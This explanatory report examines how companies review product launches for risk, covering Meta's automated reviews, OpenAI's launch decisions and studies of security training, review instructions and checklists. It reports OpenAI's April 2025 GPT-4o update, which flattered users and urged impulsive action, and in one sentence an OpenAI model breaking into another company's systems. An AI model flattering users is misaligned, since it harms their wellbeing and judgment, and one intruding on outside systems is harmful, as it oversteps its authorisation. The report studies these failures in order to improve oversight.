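Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought automated flagging could reduce duplicated work, provided that people kept a check on it. "Humans can only do so much in a period of time," she told NPR. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), writing for the campaign group EPIC in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argued that AI is not suited to the task and that regulators should hold companies accountable. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* relays a report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority over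 decisions to delay launches. That change may matter more than the automation itself. An automated first check may simply save specialists time if they can still stop a launch, but without that power, the product team has little reason to wait for their opinion.

By March 2026 the new approach was established. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI does a first pass "in most cases". Experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. Protti says that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". NPR was therefore right about the direction, and by Meta's account the company has kept its promise to involve people. Protti also reports "dramatically better outcomes", but outsiders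 cannot check this because he does not say how many risks the system misses, what share of reviews a person reads or what the audits have found.

The system also seems to do more than it did in 2025. It fills in some of the paperwork in advance and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. This could fix a weakness of self-assessment, since a system that reads the code might find a data store the team forgot to mention. It could also create a new weakness if busy engineers approve the pre-filled answers without reading them. Meta could find out which effect is larger by comparing the pre-filled forms with what its auditors later find.

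### How many serious launches would an audit catch?

Meta's audits are an important part of its defence, and what an audit can do is easier to see in an example with invented numbers. Suppose a company makes 1,000 launches a year, 50 of which carry a serious risk. Product teams recognise and escalate 70% of these, so specialists see 35, and the other 15 go ahead as low risk. Assuming for simplicity that teams never escalate a harmless launch, specialists don't see 965 of the 1,000 launches.

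The company then picks 10% of those 965 launches at random, about 97, and has specialists examine them closely before release. Even if the specialists miss nothing in the launches they review, they will find on average only 1.5 of the 15 serious ones, and the other 13.5 will reach users. In about one year in five, the audit will find none, and a manager who reads it could easily conclude that the teams' judgment is excellent.

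Other changes to the process would help more.

| Arrangement | Serious launches that reach users without specialist review (average, out of 50) |
|---|---|
| Teams recognise 70%, no audit | 15 |
| The same, with a random 10% audit | 13.5 |
| The same, with a random 20% audit | 12 |
| The same number of audits as at 10%, but all from a group of 200 launches that contains 12 of the 15 missed | 9.2 |
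| Teams recognise 90%, with a random 10% audit | 4.5 |
| Teams recognise 70%, and a second check finds 70% of what they miss | 4.5 |

In this example, teaching teams to recognise more risks would help far more than doubling the audit, if teaching could raise recognition that much. The automated second check looks just as good, but only if it can catch risks the team missed. A check based only on the team's questionnaire will tend to miss the same risks as the team, while one that also covers the code might do much better.

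Random audits are still useful because they measure how many risks the teams miss. If specialists find serious risks in two of 97 launches, the company can estimate that about 20 of all 965 launches have them. One small audit gives a very rough estimate, but several years of results would give a useful one. Audits done after release protect users less, because some may already have been harmed.

### An update that flattered its users

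OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, shows how a launch can go wrong even when experienced people have looked at it. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually detailed account for a company to give of its own mistake, OpenAI said that the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged possible dangers to mental health.

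The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. In-house experts talked to the model, which OpenAI, like the teams in the previous section, calls a "vibe check". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it.

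Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for it. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against the testers' vague unease. It relied on the metrics and went ahead with the launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

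The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account does not show that untrained people overruled experts. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers, and it writes "we decided to launch the model" without naming who decided. The deciders could have been product managers, researchers, executives or a mixture. The account is much more about how the company weighed different kinds of evidence than about anyone's lack of training.

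The favourable A/B result also deserved less weight than it received. These tests measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on approval, whether or not its advice is good. Someone with safety training might have asked how a person harmed by flattery would show up in the results. But OpenAI's staff already knew about the hazard, so the more obvious gap was that nobody had required a test for it before launch.

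The testers may look better in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about most updates, a rule that unease always blocks a launch would stop most launches. A more workable rule might let a tester's unease trigger a few days of targeted testing, as long as the company agrees to this before anyone is waiting for a release.

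OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, such as those with deception, reliability or personality, could block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This matters for sorting launches, because OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. Nine days before the release began, it had published the current Preparedness Framework, which was not meant for harms of this kind.

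### When the objection comes from inside

Commercial features can raise similar disputes. When OpenAI brought advertising to ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence the answers. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI research scientist, resigned and argued in the New York Times that users had entrusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor", and feared that commercial pressure would weaken those promises (Tech Brew, 2026). Hitzig's warning was about the future and does not show that the ads have harmed anyone. But an engineer who decides where an ad may appear in a conversation about debt or illness is also making a safety decision, one that the frameworks for catastrophic risk do not cover.

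David Robinson's criticism in October 2026 concerned the frontier models that those frameworks do cover. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his argument. OpenAI relies heavily on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson thinks that advanced AI now needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and that OpenAI is not careful enough as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

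OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Some evidence supports this. In August it paused about two weeks of training, but it did so after one of its models had broken into another company's systems.

The two sides have similar long-term aims. Five days before Robinson's article appeared, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a full, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI took the idea from other safety-critical industries, but described it as something to build towards and warned that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Robinson wants companies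 to put more into safety expertise and research before they develop more capable systems. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what companies may do in the meantime.

Iterative deployment worked tolerably well for the GPT-4o update, because the problem became visible within days and OpenAI could restore the old version. It works badly for harms that appear slowly or that nobody can reverse. Robinson is one former employee, and people who resign in protest are not representative of staff. Still, he knew the process from the inside, and he believed that the company's framework, advisory group and published safety reports had not made it careful enough.

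### Should specialists have a veto?

A specialist with a veto can stop a launch even if the product team and its managers want to go ahead. The main argument for this is that a specialist whose pay does not depend on the launch can judge a risk more freely than a product manager whose bonus depends on shipping, and who therefore has a reason to see the risk as small. Specialists also see many products, so they may recognise a problem that another team had last year. A veto also gives weight to concerns that are hard to quantify. If one of OpenAI's testers had been able to hold the GPT-4o update for a week, the company might have had time to find out what felt wrong.

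The first argument for leaving the decision with the product team is that the team knows the product. An outside specialist might approve a shop's account-closing tool without learning that closing an account also deletes the customer's receipts. The engineer who built the account system knows this but may not have realized that it matters.

Delay can also cause harm. The changes that Meta planned to approve mostly by automation included new safety features, so a slow review could leave users without protection. Specialists with a veto may also become too cautious, because people will blame them for approving something that hurts someone but will rarely notice a useful feature they blocked. Product teams may respond to the veto by splitting a risky change into several that look harmless. They may also stop thinking about risk because it has become someone else's job.

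A shortage of specialists is a weaker argument than it first appears. If a thorough review takes a specialist two working days, reviewing all 1,000 launches in the earlier example would take 2,000 days, or about nine full-time reviewers for a year. Reviewing only the 50 serious ones would take one person less than half a year. At the same pace, Meta's 1,400 privacy reviews a month would need roughly 150 people, and Meta says that more than 3,000 of its employees work primarily on privacy. Most of them no doubt have other work, but Meta's problem is more likely to be cost and waiting time than a lack of experts. The argument is much stronger for a start-up with six engineers and no specialist.

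No study described here compares companies that give specialists a veto with companies that do not, so the choice between these approaches rests on argument and a few cases. Those cases suggest the choice should depend on how quickly people would notice a harm and whether anyone could undo it. A product team can reasonably decide alone to reword a greeting, because it can change it back the same afternoon, but it should have someone else's agreement before deleting accounts.

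A temporary hold would avoid some of the problems of a full veto. The specialist could stop a launch for a fixed number of days, after which a named executive could release it by recording the reason in writing. The time limit would keep the specialist from blocking a useful product forever, and the written record would keep the executive from later claiming that nobody had mentioned the risk. At the shop, the owner could hire an outside reviewer for the account-closing tool and let them hold it for a week, which would be long enough to find out about the receipts.

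## Does training change what developers build?

In the example of a company with 1,000 launches a year, teaching product teams to recognise 90% of serious risks instead of 70% helped far more than doubling the audit. The example assumed that teaching could achieve this. Software security is a good field for testing that assumption, because companies have trained developers in it for more than twenty years and researchers can count the flaws that remain in the code.

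### How many developers have taken a course?

*Secure coding for web applications* (Kiashemshaki, Jalili Torkamani and Mahmoudi, 2025) states that 53% of developers have never received training in secure coding, and credits the figure to OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation. The foundation's own report, *Secure Software Development Education 2024 Survey* (Gerosa, Wheeler and Hendrick, 2024), found that 53% of all respondents, not just developers, had not taken a course on secure software development. Only half of the respondents were software developers, and 48% of those developers had taken a course.

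The number is about right for developers, but "never received training" overstates it. People also learn about security in other ways. Among respondents, 74% named self-study as a main source, 69% named experience on the job and 31% named workshops or seminars.

The survey provides little information about product managers. Gerosa and colleagues grouped them with directors and top executives as "management", which made up only 12% of the sample, or just under 50 people. Of that group, 44% had taken a course.

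The 398 respondents also chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on social media or through the Linux Foundation, which hosts OpenSSF. They were probably more interested in security than the average developer, so the true share of developers who have taken a course is probably lower. OpenSSF offers courses itself and used the survey to choose its next one, so it had some interest in finding a need for them. Of the 150 respondents who explained why they had not taken a course, only 13% believed they already knew enough, while 44% did not know of a good one and 44% had not found the time.

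### Four different results of training

Gerosa and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey by the training company Secure Code Warrior, in which 89% of developers said they had received enough training in secure coding. But most admitted they were unfamiliar with common vulnerabilities and how to avoid them.

"Training works" can mean at least four things: people complete the course, know more afterwards, do better on a task, or ship products with fewer flaws. The engineer at the online shop might finish a course on AI agents, correctly answer a quiz question about giving tools as little access as possible, and even build narrow access in a classroom exercise. Back at work, where building it would take an extra week, the engineer might still give the agent full access to customers' accounts. The course would look like a success on the first three measures, but customers would be no safer.

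Completion of training is the easiest result to measure, but flaws in shipped products are what matter to customers, and they are the hardest to measure.

### Freelancers with security experience did no better

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) paid developers from the freelancing site Upwork $60 each to build part of a website where people register, log in and keep a list of links. The analysis covers 159 developers, split equally into groups using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers instructed all of them to pay attention to security.

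Of the 159 developers, 138 submitted working code. Two researchers checked each of these submissions for five common flaws and gave a point for each one the developer had avoided. The flaws included unsafe password storage and SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the website runs them.

The scores were low, averaging 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant. More than 90% of the submissions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. At the shop, this flaw could let a stranger's web page close a customer's account. Only four participants mentioned doing anything to prevent such attacks.

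Google launched the paid version, Gemini Advanced, in 2024, and AI models have become much better at coding since then, so the comparison between the AI groups is a poor guide to current tools. The comparison between developers with and without security experience is more useful here.

| Average score out of 5 (number of developers) | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
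| No security experience | 1.80 (20) | 2.12 (17) | 2.68 (19) | 2.20 (56) |
| Some security experience | 1.81 (27) | 2.04 (24) | 2.00 (31) | 1.95 (82) |

Developers who reported security experience scored slightly lower overall. Jost and colleagues report two different odds ratios for this difference, 0.75 in the text (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.01) and 0.77 in the results table (0.55 to 1.10), perhaps from different versions of the analysis. Neither is statistically significant because both intervals include 1, although the interval in the text barely does.

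A rough calculation from the averages gives a range of plausible differences, from experienced developers scoring about 0.6 points lower to about 0.1 points higher, so they are unlikely to have a large advantage in this group.

This does not mean that security training fails. Jost and colleagues controlled who used Gemini but not who had security experience, so developers who had taken a course may have differed from the others in many ways, including how much effort they put into a $60 job. "Experience" was also a very broad category. Of the 159 developers, 45 had taken a course, 42 had built security features, 14 had worked on security in their spare time and 10 had worked for a security company, with some people in more than one group. Jost and colleagues combined all of these into a single yes-or-no answer, so a developer who had watched a short video years ago would count the same as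 one who had spent a decade in the field.

The analysis adjusted for how confident developers were about security. If a course improves people's code partly by making them more confident, this adjustment would hide some of the benefit.

Jost and colleagues suggest that developers with security experience may have been overconfident and paid less attention. This explanation fits the table poorly, because the two groups scored almost the same without AI. Nearly all of the gap comes from users of paid Gemini, among whom people without experience may have relied more on the AI's suggestions. The gap could also be due to chance, since that cell has only 19 people.

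General programming experience did help, though it seems to teach developers some security only slowly. The paper again gives two figures for the effect of roughly five extra years: the odds of avoiding a flaw were 1.43 times as high according to the text and 1.23 times as high according to the table.

A better test of training would choose developers at random to take a secure-coding course, make the rest wait, and compare the code that both groups write. None of the studies described here did this. In *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code*, Islam, Bethany and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative to a course, a tool they built to show junior developers which lines of their code caused a security flaw. People who had used it later became better at securing code without help, and improved more than people who had used other tools. The extra improvement was 17.0% in the paper's abstract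 but 9% in its introduction, so its size is uncertain. The junior developers in the first part of the research were all students, almost none of whom had any security training, and beginners have the most to gain. Still, teaching people with their own mistakes is a promising idea.

### Two hours of threat modelling in New York

The most encouraging evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught 25 of the command's staff threat modelling, a structured way to work out what could go wrong with a system and how to prevent it. Each attended a one-hour class, then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job with the instructor present.

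The method came from military planning. The person states an objective, then identifies the one asset everything else depends on. Next, they list what that asset must be able to do, what it needs in order to do it, and how each need could fail. Finally, they consider who or what could cause each failure and plan a defence.

At the shop, the objective might be that customers keep the accounts they want. That depends on the account system acting only on requests from an account's owner, so it needs proof of who is asking. The proof is a password, which fails if someone else, such as a former partner, knows it. The plan could therefore include a code sent to the customer's phone and a grace period before deletion. An untrained product manager could think of all this, but the method makes it harder to skip the question of who is asking.

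Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 participants said they were using the method in their daily work. They had also proposed 147 protective measures. By their own account, 33% of these were new, 31% improved on existing defences, and the city already had the rest. Over 120 days, the measures the organization adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges, and led to fixes for three previously unknown web-server vulnerabilities.

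Stevens and colleagues measured what happened to real systems, which is much better evidence than a quiz score. They counted only events recorded by defences that participants had recommended after using the method. The organization had no defences in those places before, so it is fairly clear that the new ones stopped the attacks.

It is less clear that those defences required the training. There was no control group, and an organization that invites researchers in, gives its staff time to look for weaknesses and then acts on their suggestions might have found many of the same problems without a formal method. Thirteen of the 25 participants said they learned of no new capability, requirement or vulnerability from the exercise. The participants were volunteers with an average of almost 15 years of experience in information technology and security, and most were network administrators, security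 engineers or similar technicians.

The participant most relevant to product staff may be a non-technical administrative worker who used the method to understand the danger of giving everyone access to a wiki and a shared drive. Stevens and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy by job or education, but with 25 participants they could have detected only very large ones. The study would be worth repeating with product managers.

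### What Microsoft changed besides training

Microsoft has reported large security improvements in products it shipped. In the early 2000s it introduced the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of required security steps for building software. In an interview that Microsoft published, its security specialist Michael Howard said that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. He described Windows Server 2003 as the first Microsoft operating system to use large parts of the new process.

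Other figures show a similar pattern. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reported 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, though one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities. Microsoft later said that Windows Vista was on track to have about half as many vulnerabilities as the last major update of Windows XP, despite containing more code.

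Training was part of this effort, and Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* reported that more than 15,000 Microsoft developers had received it. But Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* lists several other changes. Teams had to produce threat models during design and scan their code for flaws with automated tools. They also reviewed and tested the code in a concentrated "security push", and a team independent of the developers did a final review before release.

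The before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of the other changes. Even if the developers had learned nothing from training, the scans and the final review could still have removed many of their mistakes. But without training, the developers might have used the scanners and threat models poorly. Microsoft could have learned more by comparing how many flaws the final reviewers found in code from trained and untrained teams.

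The products also differed in ways other than their security process, and the counts include only vulnerabilities that somebody found. If people searched harder in 2003 than in 2000, the real improvement was larger than 63%. If they searched the newer product less because fewer customers had installed it, the improvement was smaller. A fall this large still suggests that the process as a whole worked, but it gives no reason to expect the same result from a company that buys the course and skips the independent review.

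### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

The largest experiment described here studied employees as email users, not as product builders. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent 19,789 employees simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. It randomly assigned employees to a control group or one of four training groups. Those in the training groups who clicked a link saw a lesson about phishing, while those in the control group saw only an error page. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses the results.

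On average, the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, or about one fewer click per 59 emails. The wording of the email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about changes to the vacation policy.

The effect was small partly because most people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Many employees assigned to training never saw a lesson, because they never clicked. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running such a programme, and a lesson that people studied might have a larger effect.

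Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but did not finish it. They may simply have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who completed a lesson without interactive questions did no better afterwards. But finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, while finishing the other kind only required pressing a button at the end, so the people who finished the interactive lessons may still have been unusually conscientious.

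The hospital also required general security training every year, as many organizations do to satisfy regulators or insurers. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. They took this as evidence that the training doesn't work, because earlier studies suggest that its benefits fade within months. A lasting benefit would also explain the result, but it seems less likely than no benefit from a yearly online course.

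Applying the 1.7 points to product staff would be a mistake, because a nurse who clicks on an email between patients decides in seconds, while a product manager may spend weeks deciding whether an agent can close accounts and can ask colleagues for advice. The lack of engagement with training probably applies to product staff too, so a company that reports how many of them it has assigned to safety training should also find out how many read it.

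### Reading a code of ethics

Some companies give developers principles instead of teaching them to find hazards. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, most of them based on real dilemmas. Roughly half first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The others read only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards.

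McNamara and colleagues found no significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals, but their experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first of two actions, compared with 59% of those who had not. With about 50 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance, but it could also be real. Reading a document before a questionnaire is a very weak form of training, and people may act differently when a manager is waiting for an answer.

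One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build such software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. This is weak evidence, because students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, but it suggests that a course for product staff should spend more time on what happened to real users of a product, such as those who received the flattering GPT-4o update, and less on principles that nobody disputes.

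### Has anyone tested responsible-AI training?

The studies of responsible AI in earlier sections do not show whether training changes what companies ship. Smith and colleagues counted taking responsible-AI training as a responsible practice in itself, and did not examine whether the people who took it built safer products. Controlled experiments of any kind were very rare among the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed. Some companies may have evaluated their courses privately, and it would help if they published the results, especially the disappointing ones.

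A good evaluation is possible but slow. Suppose the company with 1,000 launches a year trains a random half of its product teams, and the course raises the share of serious risks that teams recognise from 70% to 90%. The company would need about 60 serious launches in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 50 serious launches a year across both halves, this would take almost two and a half years. Specialists would also have to examine the launches that teams had classed as low risk, to find any serious risks the teams had missed.

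A quicker test, which could be done in an afternoon, would give every team the same ten written launch proposals, some with hidden hazards, and compare the answers of trained and untrained teams. This would only measure how teams do on a written exercise, so the company would still need to check some real launches to see whether people apply the training when a deadline is close.

### What should an AI safety course teach?

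For many security flaws, experts agree on what counts as a mistake and how to look for it, which gives security courses an advantage that AI safety courses often lack. A tester can type a database command into a form and see whether it runs, and there are well-known methods for storing passwords safely. Jost and colleagues could mark 138 programs against the same five points, though their two reviewers had to settle some disagreements through discussion.

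Testers can check for some AI hazards directly. For example, they can check whether a shop's AI agent can close the account of someone who is not in the chat, or whether the refund limit is in the tool's code. A course can teach product staff to ask for both checks, and an examiner can mark their answers right or wrong.

Many other AI harms have no agreed test. OpenAI had none for sycophancy when it released the flattering update, and the company that measured "groundedness" had not decided what score would be too low. A course cannot teach product managers how much flattery is too much if specialists have not decided.

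Threat modelling is probably a better model for such a course than lessons about known coding flaws, because it teaches people to search for hazards that nobody has listed yet. Like launch decisions, it has no answer key. In New York, two senior leaders who knew the systems judged the accuracy of each participant's analysis, and specialists could judge the work of product staff in the same way. Before writing the course, a company could ask ten specialists to review the same launch proposal separately. If they find the same hazards but disagree about whether to launch, the course can teach people to find those hazards and escalate the decision, but it should not present either choice as the correct answer.

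## Do instructions and checklists help people who are not specialists?

A good safety course takes a company months to write and its staff days to attend. Telling product staff to look for hazards whenever they review a change, or giving them a list of things to check, would take much less time. Researchers in software security have tested both ideas in the same experiment.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

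In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to do a code review, in which a developer reads a colleague's change before it goes into the product. Most were software engineers, 71% had at least three years of professional experience, and 65% reviewed code every day. The change they reviewed was 160 lines long and let users register for a website.

The researchers had planted two flaws in the program. If the database returned an error, it copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log, where anyone with access could read them. The program also scrambled its stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

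Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems and given a definition of a vulnerability. The remaining two groups received the same information and a checklist. One group's checklist was general, with 22 questions cut down from a 78-item list published by OWASP, a foundation that issues security guidance. The other group's was tailored, with seven questions, all relevant to the code they were reviewing.

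| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 | Flaws found, out of all chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 12% |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 54% |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 51% |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 57% |

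Of the 41 reviewers with the tailored checklist, 28 noticed MD5. That is 68%, but the published table gives 61%, which is probably a misprint.

The instruction made a big difference, though a smaller one than the paper's abstract suggests. Each reviewer had two flaws to find. The 33 people without instructions found 8 of a possible 66 (12%), while the 117 with instructions found 127 of a possible 234 (54%), which is about 4.5 times the probability. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction increased the probability eight times, but their figure is an odds ratio. The odds of finding a flaw rose from 8 to 58 without instructions to 127 to 107 with them, which is 8.6 times as high. The same mistake appears in the survey of product managers.

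Pooling the flaws also hides how much the improvement varied between them. The share of reviewers who noticed MD5 roughly tripled, while the share who noticed the password in the log rose from one person in 33 to almost half.

Of the 522 people who opened the study, only 165 finished it, and the researchers then excluded 15 who had not taken part properly. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if similar people stay in each group. People who knew little about security might have quit on learning that the task was about security, which would have left stronger reviewers in the three instructed groups. The paper does not break down the dropouts by group, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. Uneven dropout could explain part of the gap, but it would have to be very uneven to explain all of it.

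Instructions also helped in an experiment on writing code. Braz and colleagues describe work by Naiakshina and colleagues, who asked 40 computer science students to build a system that stored passwords. Twenty students received a task description that did not mention security, and none of them stored the passwords securely. The other 20 were told to build a secure solution, and 12 achieved at least some security. A similar study with freelance developers also found a significant benefit from asking for security.

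Some of the students who failed without the instruction could presumably have done better with it. They had treated security as outside the task because nobody had told them to include it. The engineer at the online shop may be in the same position when a ticket reads only "let the agent close accounts". The product manager could add "and make sure it can't close the wrong one" in a few seconds.

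However, both experiments tested an instruction that people read once, just before starting. The results don't show whether it would still work the fiftieth time someone saw it at the top of a ticket. Braz and colleagues also counted the flaws that reviewers found but not the harmless code they flagged by mistake, so we don't know how many false alarms the instruction caused.

### When people look but don't know what they are seeing

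The reviewers' explanations help separate inattention from lack of knowledge. Reviewers without instructions who missed the password in the log most often said they had concentrated on something other than security. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture". Among reviewers told to look for security problems who still missed the password, only one gave that reason. Six said they had overlooked it, and four said they lacked the knowledge or experience.

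Anyone who thinks to look can see that a program is writing a password into a log, but a reviewer has to know already that MD5 is weak. Ten people in the group without instructions said they missed the MD5 problem because they lacked knowledge or experience. Seven in the group that received only the instruction said the same, and almost nobody in that group gave any other reason.

Jost and colleagues paid freelancers to build a website and told them all to keep security in mind. Nearly all still left their sites open to forged requests from other web pages. A developer who has never heard of that attack can keep security in mind and still fail to prevent it.

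At the shop, an engineer told to look for ways the agent could harm a customer would probably notice that it can close any account. A product manager given the same instruction would probably not realise that the $100 refund limit belongs in the tool's code, because they would read the system prompt carefully, see the limit there and feel reassured.

Paying attention to an issue can still help people learn about it if it prompts them to look something up. One reviewer with a checklist searched Google to find out how strong MD5 was. Looking things up gets faster every year, and a reviewer can now ask an AI model about an unfamiliar term in seconds. But the reviewer has to doubt the code first. Another reviewer had seen MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice", so they saw no reason to look it up.

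Three reviewers without instructions also said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one expected "some separate security assessment". Product staff in larger companies similarly assume that legal and ethics teams will handle such problems. An instruction addressed to the reviewer at least makes clear that the check is their job.

### Why the security checklists added so little

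Braz and colleagues expected the checklists to help because each covered both flaws. Participants given the general checklist found the flaws slightly less often than those given only the instruction, and those given the tailored checklist found them slightly more often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The study was too small to show that checklists are useless. Excluding the group without instructions, it had 117 participants, fewer than the 143 the researchers had calculated they needed. In the best result for a checklist, 68% of people with the tailored version noticed MD5, compared with 61% of those with the instruction alone. With 41 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 28, which would be well worth having.

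Still, the conditions here favored a tailored checklist, because the researchers already knew the flaws when they wrote it and the software warned people who left questions unanswered. A company writing a checklist for next year's products will not know which flaws they contain.

Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 said it had helped, although ten of them could have found the flaws without it. Some said a question on the list had made them look at the log again. The checklist may well have helped them, but it could also have distracted other reviewers from something they would have noticed. The groups with checklists did about as well as the group without, so a company will learn little about whether a checklist works by asking its staff whether they like it.

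A few people said they had read the checklist only after finishing the review, or had ignored it. Others didn't know the answer to the checklist question. Asking whether a program uses a strong scrambling method helps someone who can tell a strong method from a weak one.

### Surgery: a list, or a change in how a team works?

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from operating theatres. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist at eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. The team goes through the list aloud before giving the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm who the patient is and where on the body they will operate, check that the patient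 has had antibiotics, and count the sponges and needles.

The researchers compared 3,733 patients who had operations before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had them afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Besides handing out a list, each hospital had a local leader for the project and the support of its administration. Staff attended lectures or received direct guidance, and the local leaders learned where their hospital fell short. Every hospital had to introduce a formal pause for the team to talk, and three changed where they gave antibiotics. Haynes and colleagues say the improvement probably came from a mixture of such things.

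The researchers had no control group, so they also could not rule out that staff did better because they knew they were being studied. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though the share of patients who received all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked stayed at 94%. Better communication, which the six steps barely measured, could have caused the drop, but so could the staff's knowledge that they were being studied, or chance.

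Ontario's government then unintentionally created a much larger test when it required hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

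The result for deaths is compatible with a modest benefit. The odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so deaths may have fallen by as much as a fifth or risen by about 3%. If the observed fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, from an intervention that takes a few minutes per operation. But the interval rules out a fall close to the near-halving at the eight WHO hospitals.

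Supporters of the checklist replied that Ontario had not really used it. Hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, but staff can tick the boxes without having the conversations, and a critique published by Longwoods pointed out that nobody audited the figures. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* discusses an editorial in which Lucian Leape, a doctor known for his work on medical error, made a similar point.

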